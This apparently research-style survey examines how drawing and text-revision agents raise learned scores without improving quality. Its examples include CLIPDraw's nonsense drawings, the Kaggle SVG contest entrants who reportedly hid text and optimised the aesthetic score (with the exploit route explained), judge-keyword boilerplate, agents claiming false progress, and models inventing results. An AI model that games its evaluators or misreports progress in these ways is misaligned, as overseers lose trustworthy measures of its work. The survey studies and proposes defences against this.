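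A 16-by-16 map of patch similarities could point the agent to the area around the mouth, for example, but the agent would still have to work out whether to move, darken or redraw it. A written correction can specify the change if the model giving it sees well enough. The agent could then use DINOv2 similarity to check the result, which is an easier use of the score than choosing the stroke.

Researchers could test these scores by saving pairs of successive canvases from several pencil drawings and asking people which of each pair was closer to the original. They could then count how often SSIM, LPIPS, whole-image DINOv2 and patch DINOv2 ranked the pairs the same way. In a second trial, they could give agents each score during the work and have people judge the finished drawings. A score that matched people's choices in the first trial could still lead to poor drawings in the second, because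 an agent can repeat a mistake that raises the score. The calculation with 30 revisions doesn't account for this because it treats errors as random.

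## Pictures that raise a learned score without looking better

A score from a trained network is still a proxy, even if it matches people's choices more often than SSIM does. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a program that adjusts coloured curves to raise a drawing's CLIP similarity to a written prompt. With one precaution removed, the program produced drawings that "score high numerically, but are nonsense when viewed by humans".

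### Strokes adjusted for CLIP

CLIPDraw starts with randomly placed curves on a white background. Between three and five control points set the path of each curve, and further numbers set its thickness, colour and opacity. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Render the curves as an image.
2. Make several copies of the image, and give each one a random tilt in perspective and a random crop.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of each copy and its embedding of the prompt.
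4. Work out how moving, thickening or recolouring each curve would change the total similarity, and adjust all the curves slightly in the direction that raises it.

If $R(\theta)$ is the rendered drawing, $T_j$ the alteration of copy $j$, $e$ the embedding of an image and $t$ the embedding of the prompt, the program maximises

$$S(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \cos\big(e(T_j(R(\theta))),\; t\big)$$

Frans and colleagues used 256 curves, eight copies and 250 rounds of adjustment in their main comparison. Each curve has four control points, and the whole drawing has about 3,300 adjustable numbers. A drawing usually takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics processor.

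The altered copies are the precaution. A pattern that raises the similarity only when every pixel is in exactly the right place stops working when a crop shifts the image, whereas a recognisable cat still looks like a cat. The comparison covered these three versions, among others:

| What the program adjusted | Altered copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | Yes | Recognisable drawings |
| Strokes | No | High scores, but nonsense to a viewer |
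| Single pixels | Yes | Interesting textures without coherent shapes |

Neither drawing with strokes nor the altered copies were enough on their own. The researchers judged the results by eye, but they say they hand-picked examples only in other parts of the paper.

Using fewer strokes restricts the program further. Its Eiffel Tower is a few straight lines with 16 strokes, but gains depth, shading and a background with more. *CLIPDraw++* (2025) replaces the free curves with circles, semicircles and straight lines, on the grounds that curves allow a needlessly wide range of structures.

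Cropping does not prevent every way of raising the score. For "Yeti taking a selfie", CLIPDraw drew letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner, much as the SVG models in an earlier experiment wrote their prompts on their pictures. For "Fast Food", it drew hamburgers and two joggers in a race. Frans and colleagues reduced the lettering in one drawing by penalising similarity to the phrase "words and text". But many such penalties had almost no effect, and none that they tried, including one for similarity to "a low-quality drawing", reliably improved quality.

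### Many roses instead of one

CLIPDraw's pictures can be cluttered even with the altered copies. *Exploring Enhancements to Text-to-drawing Methods Based on vision-language models*, a 2024 Stanford report by Ho, gives several examples. When prompted for roses, CLIPDraw scattered incomplete ones across the canvas among messy patches of colour, and CLIP still gave the drawing a high score. When prompted for a puppy, CLIPDraw produced several golden patches, while Ho's modified version drew a dog in a sensible position.

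Ho partly blames the random starting positions, from which strokes can get stuck much as a hill climb can. But cleaner starting positions helped little on their own, and Ho identifies the CLIP score as the root cause.

The random crops, a precaution against nonsense, may add to the clutter by encouraging repetition. A canvas covered in roses matches the prompt wherever the crop falls, but a canvas with one rose in the middle matches less well when a crop cuts through it. An experiment with larger and smaller crops could test this.

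To reduce the clutter, Ho first had an image generator make a picture from the prompt. The program placed its first strokes over the important parts of that picture, then adjusted them to improve both CLIP similarity and LPIPS, the distance between deep features, measured against the generated picture. The drawings improved as Ho gave LPIPS more weight, although LPIPS alone did slightly worse than the combination. The generated picture also changed the task from illustrating words to copying an image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding a second score.

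Ho also used a held-out image classifier to score the drawings. For "A robot holding a balloon", it scored CLIPDraw's messy drawing slightly higher than the one Ho preferred, because the messy one contained many balloons. The modified program scored 13% higher on average across 50 prompts, but these were chosen to leave out such cases, which inflates the figure. The balloon example shows that a held-out score gives little protection against a mistake that raises it too.

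Repetition should be less of a problem in a copy of the Mona Lisa, because a second sitter would probably make the drawing's embedding less like the painting's, whereas the word "roses" fits one flower or twenty. Even with a reference image, a drawing can change in many ways with little effect on its embedding, because a small version of CLIP reduces the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image to 512 numbers. From any starting picture, tiny changes in at least 150,016 independent directions leave the embedding the same, to a first approximation.

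### Kaggle's Drawing with LLMs contest

In 2025 the contest platform Kaggle challenged entrants to build programs that turn written descriptions into SVG drawings. Ansah trained a model for the contest and lists its rules in *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*. A drawing could be at most 10,000 bytes, use only permitted kinds of shape and attribute, and contain no photographs or outside data. A program had five minutes to return each drawing.

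A copy of what appears to be the contest's scoring code, hosted on Hugging Face, combines three measurements. For the first, $Q$, a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about the drawing, and the program averages the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. The second, $A$, is an aesthetic score calculated from the drawing's CLIP embedding. The third, $T$, is a penalty for writing. The result is

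$$\text{Score} = \frac{1.25\,QA}{0.25\,Q + A} \times T, \qquad T = \min\left(1,\; e^{4-n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of characters that the same vision-language model reads in the picture. Four characters cost nothing, five cut the score to 37% of its value, and ten cut it to 0.25%.

The formula gives $Q$ most of the weight, but it also rewards improving whichever measurement is lower. A drawing with $Q = 0.9$, $A = 0.5$ and no writing scores 0.78. Raising $Q$ to 1 would increase the score to 0.83, while raising $A$ to 0.8 would increase it to 0.88. Once most of the questions about a drawing are answered correctly, the aesthetic score offers more room for improvement.

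Before measuring $Q$ and $A$, the code crops up to 3% from each side of the picture, compresses it as a JPEG, smooths it in several ways and compresses it again. These steps, labeled "defenses" in a code comment, have the same purpose as CLIPDraw's altered copies, since a pattern that depends on exact pixels is unlikely to survive them.

They did not stop the leading entrants. In *SVG Diffusion*, clarkkev, who finished fourth, reports being the only one of the top five who didn't "attack" the scoring. According to clarkkev, the first- and second-placed entrants worked out how to hide text in their drawings, and those in third and fifth optimised the aesthetic score directly. clarkkev competed against the other four, so isn't a neutral witness, but the scoring code makes both attacks plausible.

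The check for writing runs on a version of the picture with only a light crop and compression, while the questions use the heavily smoothed version. Text hidden by fine detail until the smoothing removes that detail could therefore influence the answers without counting as writing. This is one possible method, and the winners may have used another.

The aesthetic score is easier to analyse. The network that calculates it has five layers, but each one only multiplies and adds, with nothing in between to bend the result. Five such layers in a row are equivalent to one, so for an embedding $e$ scaled to length 1, the score is

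$$A = \frac{w\cdot e + b}{10} = \frac{\lVert w\rVert\cos(e,w) + b}{10}$$

where $w$ is a fixed list of 768 numbers and $b$ is a constant. Raising $A$ is therefore the same problem as raising CLIP similarity to a prompt, with $w$ in place of the prompt's embedding. CLIPDraw's method would work on it almost unchanged and fits easily within the five-minute limit. And because $w$ is the same for every description, a pattern that raises the score of one drawing may well do so for others.

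The smoothing makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. An entrant who has the scoring code can apply the same filters to each trial drawing and keep only the patterns that survive them. The defences would work better against an entrant who didn't know what defences were in use.

clarkkev instead trained an image generator to produce pictures in a style that suits SVG, converted each picture into rough shapes, and refined the shapes with the same kind of renderer that CLIPDraw uses. Fourth place shows that a drawing method could compete without attacking the score. Since three attacks finished above it, the contest still rewarded them.

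### Watercolours painted in code

In August 2026 the designer Surya Narreddi posted a video of watercolours painted by a language model that writes JavaScript. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes an open reproduction of an earlier stage of the project. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to paint a peach hibiscus using p5.brush, a library that simulates pigment and paper. The model never saw its paintings. Its reward had four parts:

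| Part | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | 60% | How often a vision model prefers the painting to chosen examples |
| HPSv3 | 30% | How much people in general would like the picture, as predicted by a preference model |
| Validity | 5% | Whether the code runs, paints something and avoids known cheats |
| Length | 5% | Whether the code is reasonably long |

For the pairwise judgement, a program randomly draws four examples from a collection of 178 that the project's developer rated by hand, two from those rated "love" and two from those rated "okay". The vision model compares the new painting with each example in both orders, and the score is the share of comparisons the new painting wins. If each order counts separately, one extra win in eight adds 0.075 to the reward, more than the whole length term is worth.

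The instructions allow only ten of the library's 47 methods, because lines, hatching and custom brushes would break the watercolour look. To block cheats, the validity check rejects text on the canvas, near-empty pictures and code that bypasses the watercolour library. The problems Hugging Face reports from the training runs were less dramatic than these cheats.

#### Fewer bad paintings

The developer trained three versions of the model with different weights.

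| Judge weight | HPSv3 weight | Steps | Average reward, first third | Average reward, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 60% | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 30% | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The rewards are different mixtures, so only the change within each row is meaningful. In the run without the judge, the median painting's reward rose by 0.155, but the best painting's rose by only 0.034. According to HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*, the page that accompanies the trained model, the number of paintings scoring below 0.3 fell from 33 to 11. The page concludes that the model learned to avoid bad paintings, not to paint better ones. The average reward rose by 0.13, which on its own could have been mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to paint better ones.

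Hugging Face suggests that extra pigment stopped raising the HPSv3 score once a picture had petals around a centre and a stem. In the run that gave the judge the most weight, the good paintings improved too. HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-judge-led* reports that the share of comparisons won rose from 0.36 to 0.70 and the paint covered 23% of the canvas instead of 11%.

That improvement was measured by the same judge that trained the model, and nobody tested whether this judge would score the same image the same way twice. The developer found the paintings from this run more diverse and interesting than those from the other two, but the developer isn't a held-out judge, because their own ratings defined the reward.

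#### The same flower again

Within each run, the paintings came to look alike. The reward scores each picture separately and all the examples show hibiscuses, so a model that has found one successful flower gains nothing by painting a different one. Each painting may be good on its own, and the repetition is visible only when many are compared, which is not part of the reward. Hugging Face proposes using a more varied collection of examples.

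The score could also change when the paintings looked much the same. Between the 11th and 12th steps of one run, the average reward dropped by about half a point, mostly because the 12th step sampled the hardest examples of the run. The two sets of paintings looked close to the developer. This was workable in training because all eight paintings in a step were compared with the same examples. A revision loop compares versions from different steps, so a keep-best rule with this judge would need to use the same examples every time. Otherwise it could keep a worse drawing because that drawing had been compared with easier examples.

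The developer also fixed how training handled software failures. Previously, if a painting took too long to render or the scoring model didn't respond, the painting received a zero, as though it were bad. This affected about 1.5% of attempts overall and 5.2% in the worst run. The developer now leaves these attempts out of training.

#### Asking the judge a leading question

The wording of a question can make a vision model judge a drawing too favorably. OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, which scores drawings of animals riding vehicles, describes a judge that answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a pelican riding a bicycle. The judge called the same picture "a cartoon duck" when asked only to describe it. The scoring system therefore has the judge describe each picture before being told the task. Scores also vary by judge, with two Qwen models giving the same drawing 0.64 and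 0.88.

Dropping the learned judge is not a safe alternative. When OpenEnv trained a small model on geometry checks alone, the average score on those checks rose from 0.37 to about 0.63, but the model never learned to draw a bird. A drawing can pass every check with two equal circles, a bar between them and any blob on top. The failure was visible in the vision model's scores, which were not used in that training and stayed close to zero.

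### How small a change can matter

In these cases, a person can see what is wrong with the picture, but learned scores can also respond strongly to changes that nobody can see. The paper that introduced LipSim, the similarity score used in the image reconstruction game, showed that such changes can distort DreamSim's scores, even though they agree well with people's judgments on ordinary pictures.

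The reason is that a digital image has so many values to adjust. If the score's response to a small change in value $i$ is $g_i$, then changing each value by $\delta_i$ alters the score by about

$$\Delta S \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose that raising or lowering any one of the 150,528 values by a single grey level, out of 255, moves the score by one millionth. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.0004. An optimiser that uses the sign of every $g_i$ can make every change raise the score, for a total rise of 0.15. Both altered images would look identical to the original. The optimiser's advantage over random changes grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is larger for high-resolution images.

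The approximation holds only for small changes, and a real network responds to some values far more than to others. But the approximation explains why testing a score with random noise can make it seem much more stable than it is.

LipSim limits the effect with a network that cannot stretch distances. If two images differ by a certain amount, their embeddings $f$ can differ by no more than that amount:

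$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le \lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The distance on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Suppose the embeddings of two drawings are 0.50 and 0.60 away from that of the reference image. Moving the second drawing ahead of the first then requires changing its pixels by a distance of at least 0.10. This limit applies to any optimiser because it follows from how the network is built.

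However, the guarantee covers only very small changes. Changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by one grey level is invisible, but it is a distance of 1.5. If the embeddings have a length of at most 1, no two of them can be more than 2 apart, so the guarantee can never cover a change larger than 2. A short pencil stroke that turns 100 white pixels mid-grey is a change of 8.7, well beyond that limit.

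LipSim's guarantee has almost no direct value for an agent that draws with pencils, because every stroke takes the drawing outside the protected range. Stability also doesn't ensure that a score matches human judgement, and in the reconstruction game LipSim did little better than chance at picking the version that people thought closer.

### What an agent can do with a pencil

An agent with simulated pencils can't make the invisible changes that mislead DreamSim. Each stroke darkens many neighbouring pixels, and the score might rise with some and fall with others, which would cancel much of the effect. The agent also doesn't know the values of $g_i$ and gets only a few dozen scores in a run, whereas CLIPDraw calculates how every curve should change at each of its 250 steps.

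Coarse strokes protect the agent from such pictures less than its lack of a gradient and small number of trials do. CLIPDraw's nonsense drawings consisted entirely of strokes, and 3,300 adjustable numbers were enough to produce them.

Without a gradient, the agent would have to rely on exploits it can think of. A model that has read about CLIP may know that CLIP responds to written words, and adding a word to the drawing takes only a few strokes. This would help most when the score compares the drawing with a prompt, and might lower the score when the comparison is with a painting that contains no writing. The agent could also concentrate on what the score measures best, such as the overall composition, and neglect what it measures poorly, such as the expression on a face.

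Simple checks would catch some of this. The software could reject drawings with writing on them. It could also calculate the similarity over several slightly shifted crops of the copy and the reference image, using the same crops each time. A separate vision model could describe the finished drawing without being told what it should show. Someone should still look at the highest-scoring versions, since the balloons fooled a classifier that wasn't used to make the drawing.

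These protections depend on the agent having only drawing commands. If it can also run code and has a copy of the scoring model, it can write its own optimiser, calculate the gradient and convert the result into pencil strokes. The third- and fifth-placed Kaggle entrants optimised an aesthetic score directly within a 10,000-byte drawing, and a capable coding agent could try the same.

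## Text revision loops in which the judge's score outruns quality

The clearest measurements of proxy over-optimisation without training come from essays, because people can grade every draft on the same rubric the judge model uses. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author used the score and suggestions to rewrite the essay.

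### Essays that pleased only the judge

The experiment started from 23 essays written by people and ran for five rounds. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. The rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 runs per model.

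Three people with a background in the humanities graded each essay. No grader saw two drafts from the same run, so nobody could reward a draft for being newer. An "offline" copy of the model also graded each draft separately, without seeing the conversation, and its scores did not influence later drafts.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge then marked the revised essays much higher than the graders did, and in the last round the graders' marks fell while the judge's stayed level. The paper plots this gap as curves but doesn't give figures for it. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the graders' marks stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

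In one published sample run, a judge scored an essay about a student's struggle to lead a choral speaking team. The original averaged 5.8 over five criteria. The first rewrite averaged 7.6, and the judge asked for deeper reflection on what the experience had meant. The author made the wind howl "relentlessly" and added two closing sentences about trust and motivation. The average rose to 8.6, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the text unchanged, and the judge gave it 8.0.

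Sharing the same history mattered more than having a lot of it. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, GPT-3.5's marks clearly diverged from the graders', more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. (With 23 runs per combination, a modest gap could still have been there.)

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline copy was also the same model and its marks stayed close to the graders'. Something in the conversation raised the marks, perhaps the author's revisions in response to the judge's requests. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

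GPT-4 still gave higher marks than the graders did, but the gap was smaller, and the graders' marks also rose in the later rounds. That is encouraging, but a comparison of two models can't establish that more capable models are safer.

### Feedback from the outside world

Pan and colleagues call this failure in-context reward hacking, because the score and the quality diverge within a conversation while the model's weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a concurrent paper by Alexander Pan and three co-authors, used the term for harmful side effects. In its example, as Pan and colleagues summarise it, an agent repeatedly rewrites tweets to attract more engagement. If a sharper tone draws more reactions, the next version starts from the sharper tweet and can go further. Engagement and toxicity both rose over the rounds.

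The readers in that experiment were simulated, but the mechanism requires only that the agent can see a reaction. The score accurately showed that engagement had increased, but something it didn't measure got worse. Similarly, an agent guided by greyscale SSIM could improve a drawing's shading while getting the colours wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a working system in which an agent identified defects and wrote a rationale for each one, a judge graded the rationales, and an optimiser revised the agent's instructions. The optimiser found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so it instructed the agent to begin every rationale with boilerplate containing them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at identifying defects didn't change.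 Wahi also notes that such an instruction affects every later answer, whereas a bad edit in one conversation spoils only one essay.

### What newer models do

The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later studies found inflated scores in some loops and almost none in others, but few of them had people grade every round as Pan and colleagues did.

The most recent closely related study, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.6 Sol revise patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. In half the conditions, the model received a written report from a separate judge, and in the other half it was only told to improve the draft. The table gives the judge's average scores out of ten.

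| Reasoning setting | First draft | After unguided revision | After revision with the judge's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The reports helped, but on the Instant setting about 70% of the gain came without them. The judge that wrote the reports also gave the final scores, so some of the remaining gain may reflect its preferences.

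A patent attorney then marked 22 drafts independently. The judge's overall marks were 1.85 points higher on average and had a correlation of 0.72 with the attorney's. For the figures, the judge's marks were 2.61 points higher but ranked the drafts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. For the strength of the claims, the average marks almost matched, but the correlation was only 0.10. Inflated marks do less harm to a revision loop than poor ranking, because a judge that adds the same amount to every draft still picks the right one. The attorney's marks don't show whether the gap widened from round to round, as it did in the essay experiment.

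#### Claimed progress on a web page

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to edit a sign-up page so that more visitors would register. A hidden program counted registrations from simulated visitors, using features such as text length and the number of steps. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them registrations stayed flat or fell. A loop that relied on these claims accepted every edit and ended 19% below its best page.

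Using a stronger model as the judge instead of the agent did not solve the problem. The stronger model read the whole page, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the edits it accepted reduced registrations, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the judge could tell from the page whether the agent had succeeded, the same model never wrongly accepted an edit.

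Copying a picture resembles the second task in one respect, since a judge with both images has the information it needs to assess likeness, though it may not see well enough to use it. Park and Choi's study is also a small pilot, and its "visitors" follow a formula.

#### Cosmetic edits to research papers

A rise in a judge's scores can also be noise. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, put 984 research papers through ten rounds of review and editing, with one Qwen model as both reviewer and editor. They compared three kinds of editing with repeated reviews of the unedited papers.

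| Editing allowed | Lower score | Same score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reviewed again | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Default instructions | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Without any edits, 55% of the papers got a different score the second time. Cosmetic editing did slightly better than that baseline. Allowing the model to invent results helped less, perhaps because it mostly declined or because the changes introduced contradictions. No people reviewed the edited papers, so clearer writing may have justified some of the higher scores.

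#### Cases with little or no gap

Some loops raise the score and the quality together. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that model reviewers gave revised papers higher scores, and a manual check of 22 pairs was consistent with real improvement. In *LLM Review* (2026), agents wrote creative pieces and revised them after blind peer review. The judge's average scores were within 0.02 of people's on a five-point scale, but the two agreed only moderately on individual pieces.

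The gap also depends on how much is left to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen models on their own verdicts about their answers to maths problems. In the main test, which suppressed step-by-step reasoning, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the answers and a share $a$ is correct, then

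$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

The number of wrong answers limits how many the judge can wrongly accept. When the model reasoned in steps and got 84% right, the gap was only 0.09. Zhou also found inflated acceptance without training, when a program selected the answer the judge rated highest among many.

Adding judges helped little, because a panel from three model families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9%. A judge of drawings could do something similar by noting where the eyes and hands are in the reference image before it looks at the copy, though nobody has tested this.

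Evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that models are too fond of their own work. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges favour their own answers and those of related models. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether four mid-tier models would accept corrections that a program had verified. The models rejected 15% of the corrections to their own drafts, compared with 20% when a different model judged the same drafts, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model may therefore overrate its own drawing and still accept a specific correction to it.

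### The rise and fall of true quality

Selecting harder on an imperfect score usually helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the point at which it starts to hurt. The researchers couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers for a proxy and checked them against the gold model.

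One of their methods was best-of-$n$. A language model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The selected answers move away from the model's ordinary ones by

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score follows

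$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how well the proxy works at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it fails under pressure. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, it develops like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
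| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Choosing from 43 answers instead of 16 adds almost nothing, and choosing from 60,000 loses nearly all of the gain. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Quality rose and fell similarly with reinforcement learning, for which the formula has $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

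Random error in the proxy explains why the gains shrink but not why they turn into losses. Suppose the proxy is true quality $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and both average zero. If $X$ is also normally distributed, an answer with a proxy score of $s$ has an expected quality of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, and quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in quality mainly to unfamiliar answers, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

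Quality suffered less when the proxy was larger or had been trained on more data. A larger language model started with better answers and had less to gain, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's. The experiments did not measure how the gold model differs from real people, whose ratings of the answers might have started to fall sooner.

Later work supports the overall pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the highest true gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Under that fit, each further improvement takes many times more data.

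The curve is common but not universal. Wahi lists other patterns that researchers have derived, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The last pattern may fit SSIM best, because SSIM's faults appear in the middle of its range and disappear at a perfect score.

### Stopping before the fall

If quality rises and then falls, the agent should stop near the peak, but it can't see the true score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that is provably safe under certain conditions. Its experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a goal. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised a flawed proxy.

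The explanation is geometric. The available behaviours are points that together form a solid with flat sides, and the proxy and the true reward each increase in a particular direction. If the angle between those directions is less than 90°, the first steps towards a higher proxy also raise the true reward. Once the agent reaches a flat side, it has to move along that side to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

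Progress on the proxy slows at each such turn, which gives a warning. If $J_i$ is the proxy reward after step $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the agent's behaviour, the rule is to stop when

$$\frac{J_{i+1}-J_i}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the fastest possible rate of progress on the proxy, and $\theta$ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. If $\theta$ is 30°, the agent stops once its progress per unit of change drops below half the maximum rate.

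The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also requires a correct upper limit on $\theta$. If the proxy is further from the truth than the designer believes, the agent may do as much damage as it would without the rule. A second guarantee, that the rule picks the best stopping point on the path for the worst case, also assumes that progress slows steadily. If it doesn't, the agent may stop too soon, but it remains safe.

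Nobody knows the angle $\theta$ between SSIM and human judgement, and it could change as a drawing develops. The proof also relies on rewards that add up over an agent's actions, and SSIM's patch formula doesn't add up that way. For a drawing agent, the result supports only the rule of thumb that large edits are a reason to stop if they barely raise the score.

### Essay judges and picture scores

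*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes judges that gave high scores to answers for asserting their own correctness, so it had a judge quote supporting text before awarding credit. Boilerplate and self-praise should likewise raise an agent's score from a vision model that reads its comments on the drawing. They should have no effect on SSIM or DINOv2 similarity, which are computed only from the images.

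The same rigidity makes SSIM harder to repair than a written rubric, which can be revised when it proves misleading, sometimes by the model following it. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models initially exploited flawed instructions 50–70% of the time, but rewriting the instructions typically reduced this exploitation by more than 90%. An agent that notices a smear has a high SSIM score can ignore the score but cannot correct it.

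Shared history can't inflate SSIM either, because an unchanged canvas gets the same score in every round. But it could inflate an agent's own rating of its drawing. An agent that receives no score judges its canvas in the same conversation where it drew it, and that setup produced the widest gap in the essay experiment. If the finding transfers to pictures, hiding SSIM would leave the agent relying on its own judgment, which would grow more lenient as it worked. A fresh copy of the model, shown only the reference image and the canvas, should be a better critic.

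An essay judge's main advantage is that it can name a fault, but even accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a good revision. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models exact feedback on their texts for up to eight rounds. On tasks that required an exact length, several models kept improving into the later rounds, but on tasks about word choice most of the gains came early. A length target shows the model whether to add or cut text, while a bare SSIM score doesn't show which way to change a drawing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models revise more often than people do, and that helpful and harmful revisions are about equally common. In that case, a score may be most useful for rejecting bad edits.

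In one version of Park and Choi's loop, the agent learned only whether the hidden program had accepted its edit. It ended with an average of 110 registrations, compared with 113 when it also saw the numbers. A drawing loop could likewise use SSIM to accept or reject revisions without showing the agent a score.

Diminishing and then negative returns should also occur with pictures, since they require only an imperfect score and enough selection, but when they would set in is unknown. The best-of-$n$ formula assumes $n$ separate attempts, whereas each canvas in a drawing run builds on the last, so 22 looks are not equivalent to a choice among 22 drawings. The effects of model size and shared history are also untested for drawing agents. Repeating the essay experiment with drawings would settle much of this. The agent, a fresh copy of the same model and a group of people would each score every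 canvas, with no person seeing two canvases from the same run.
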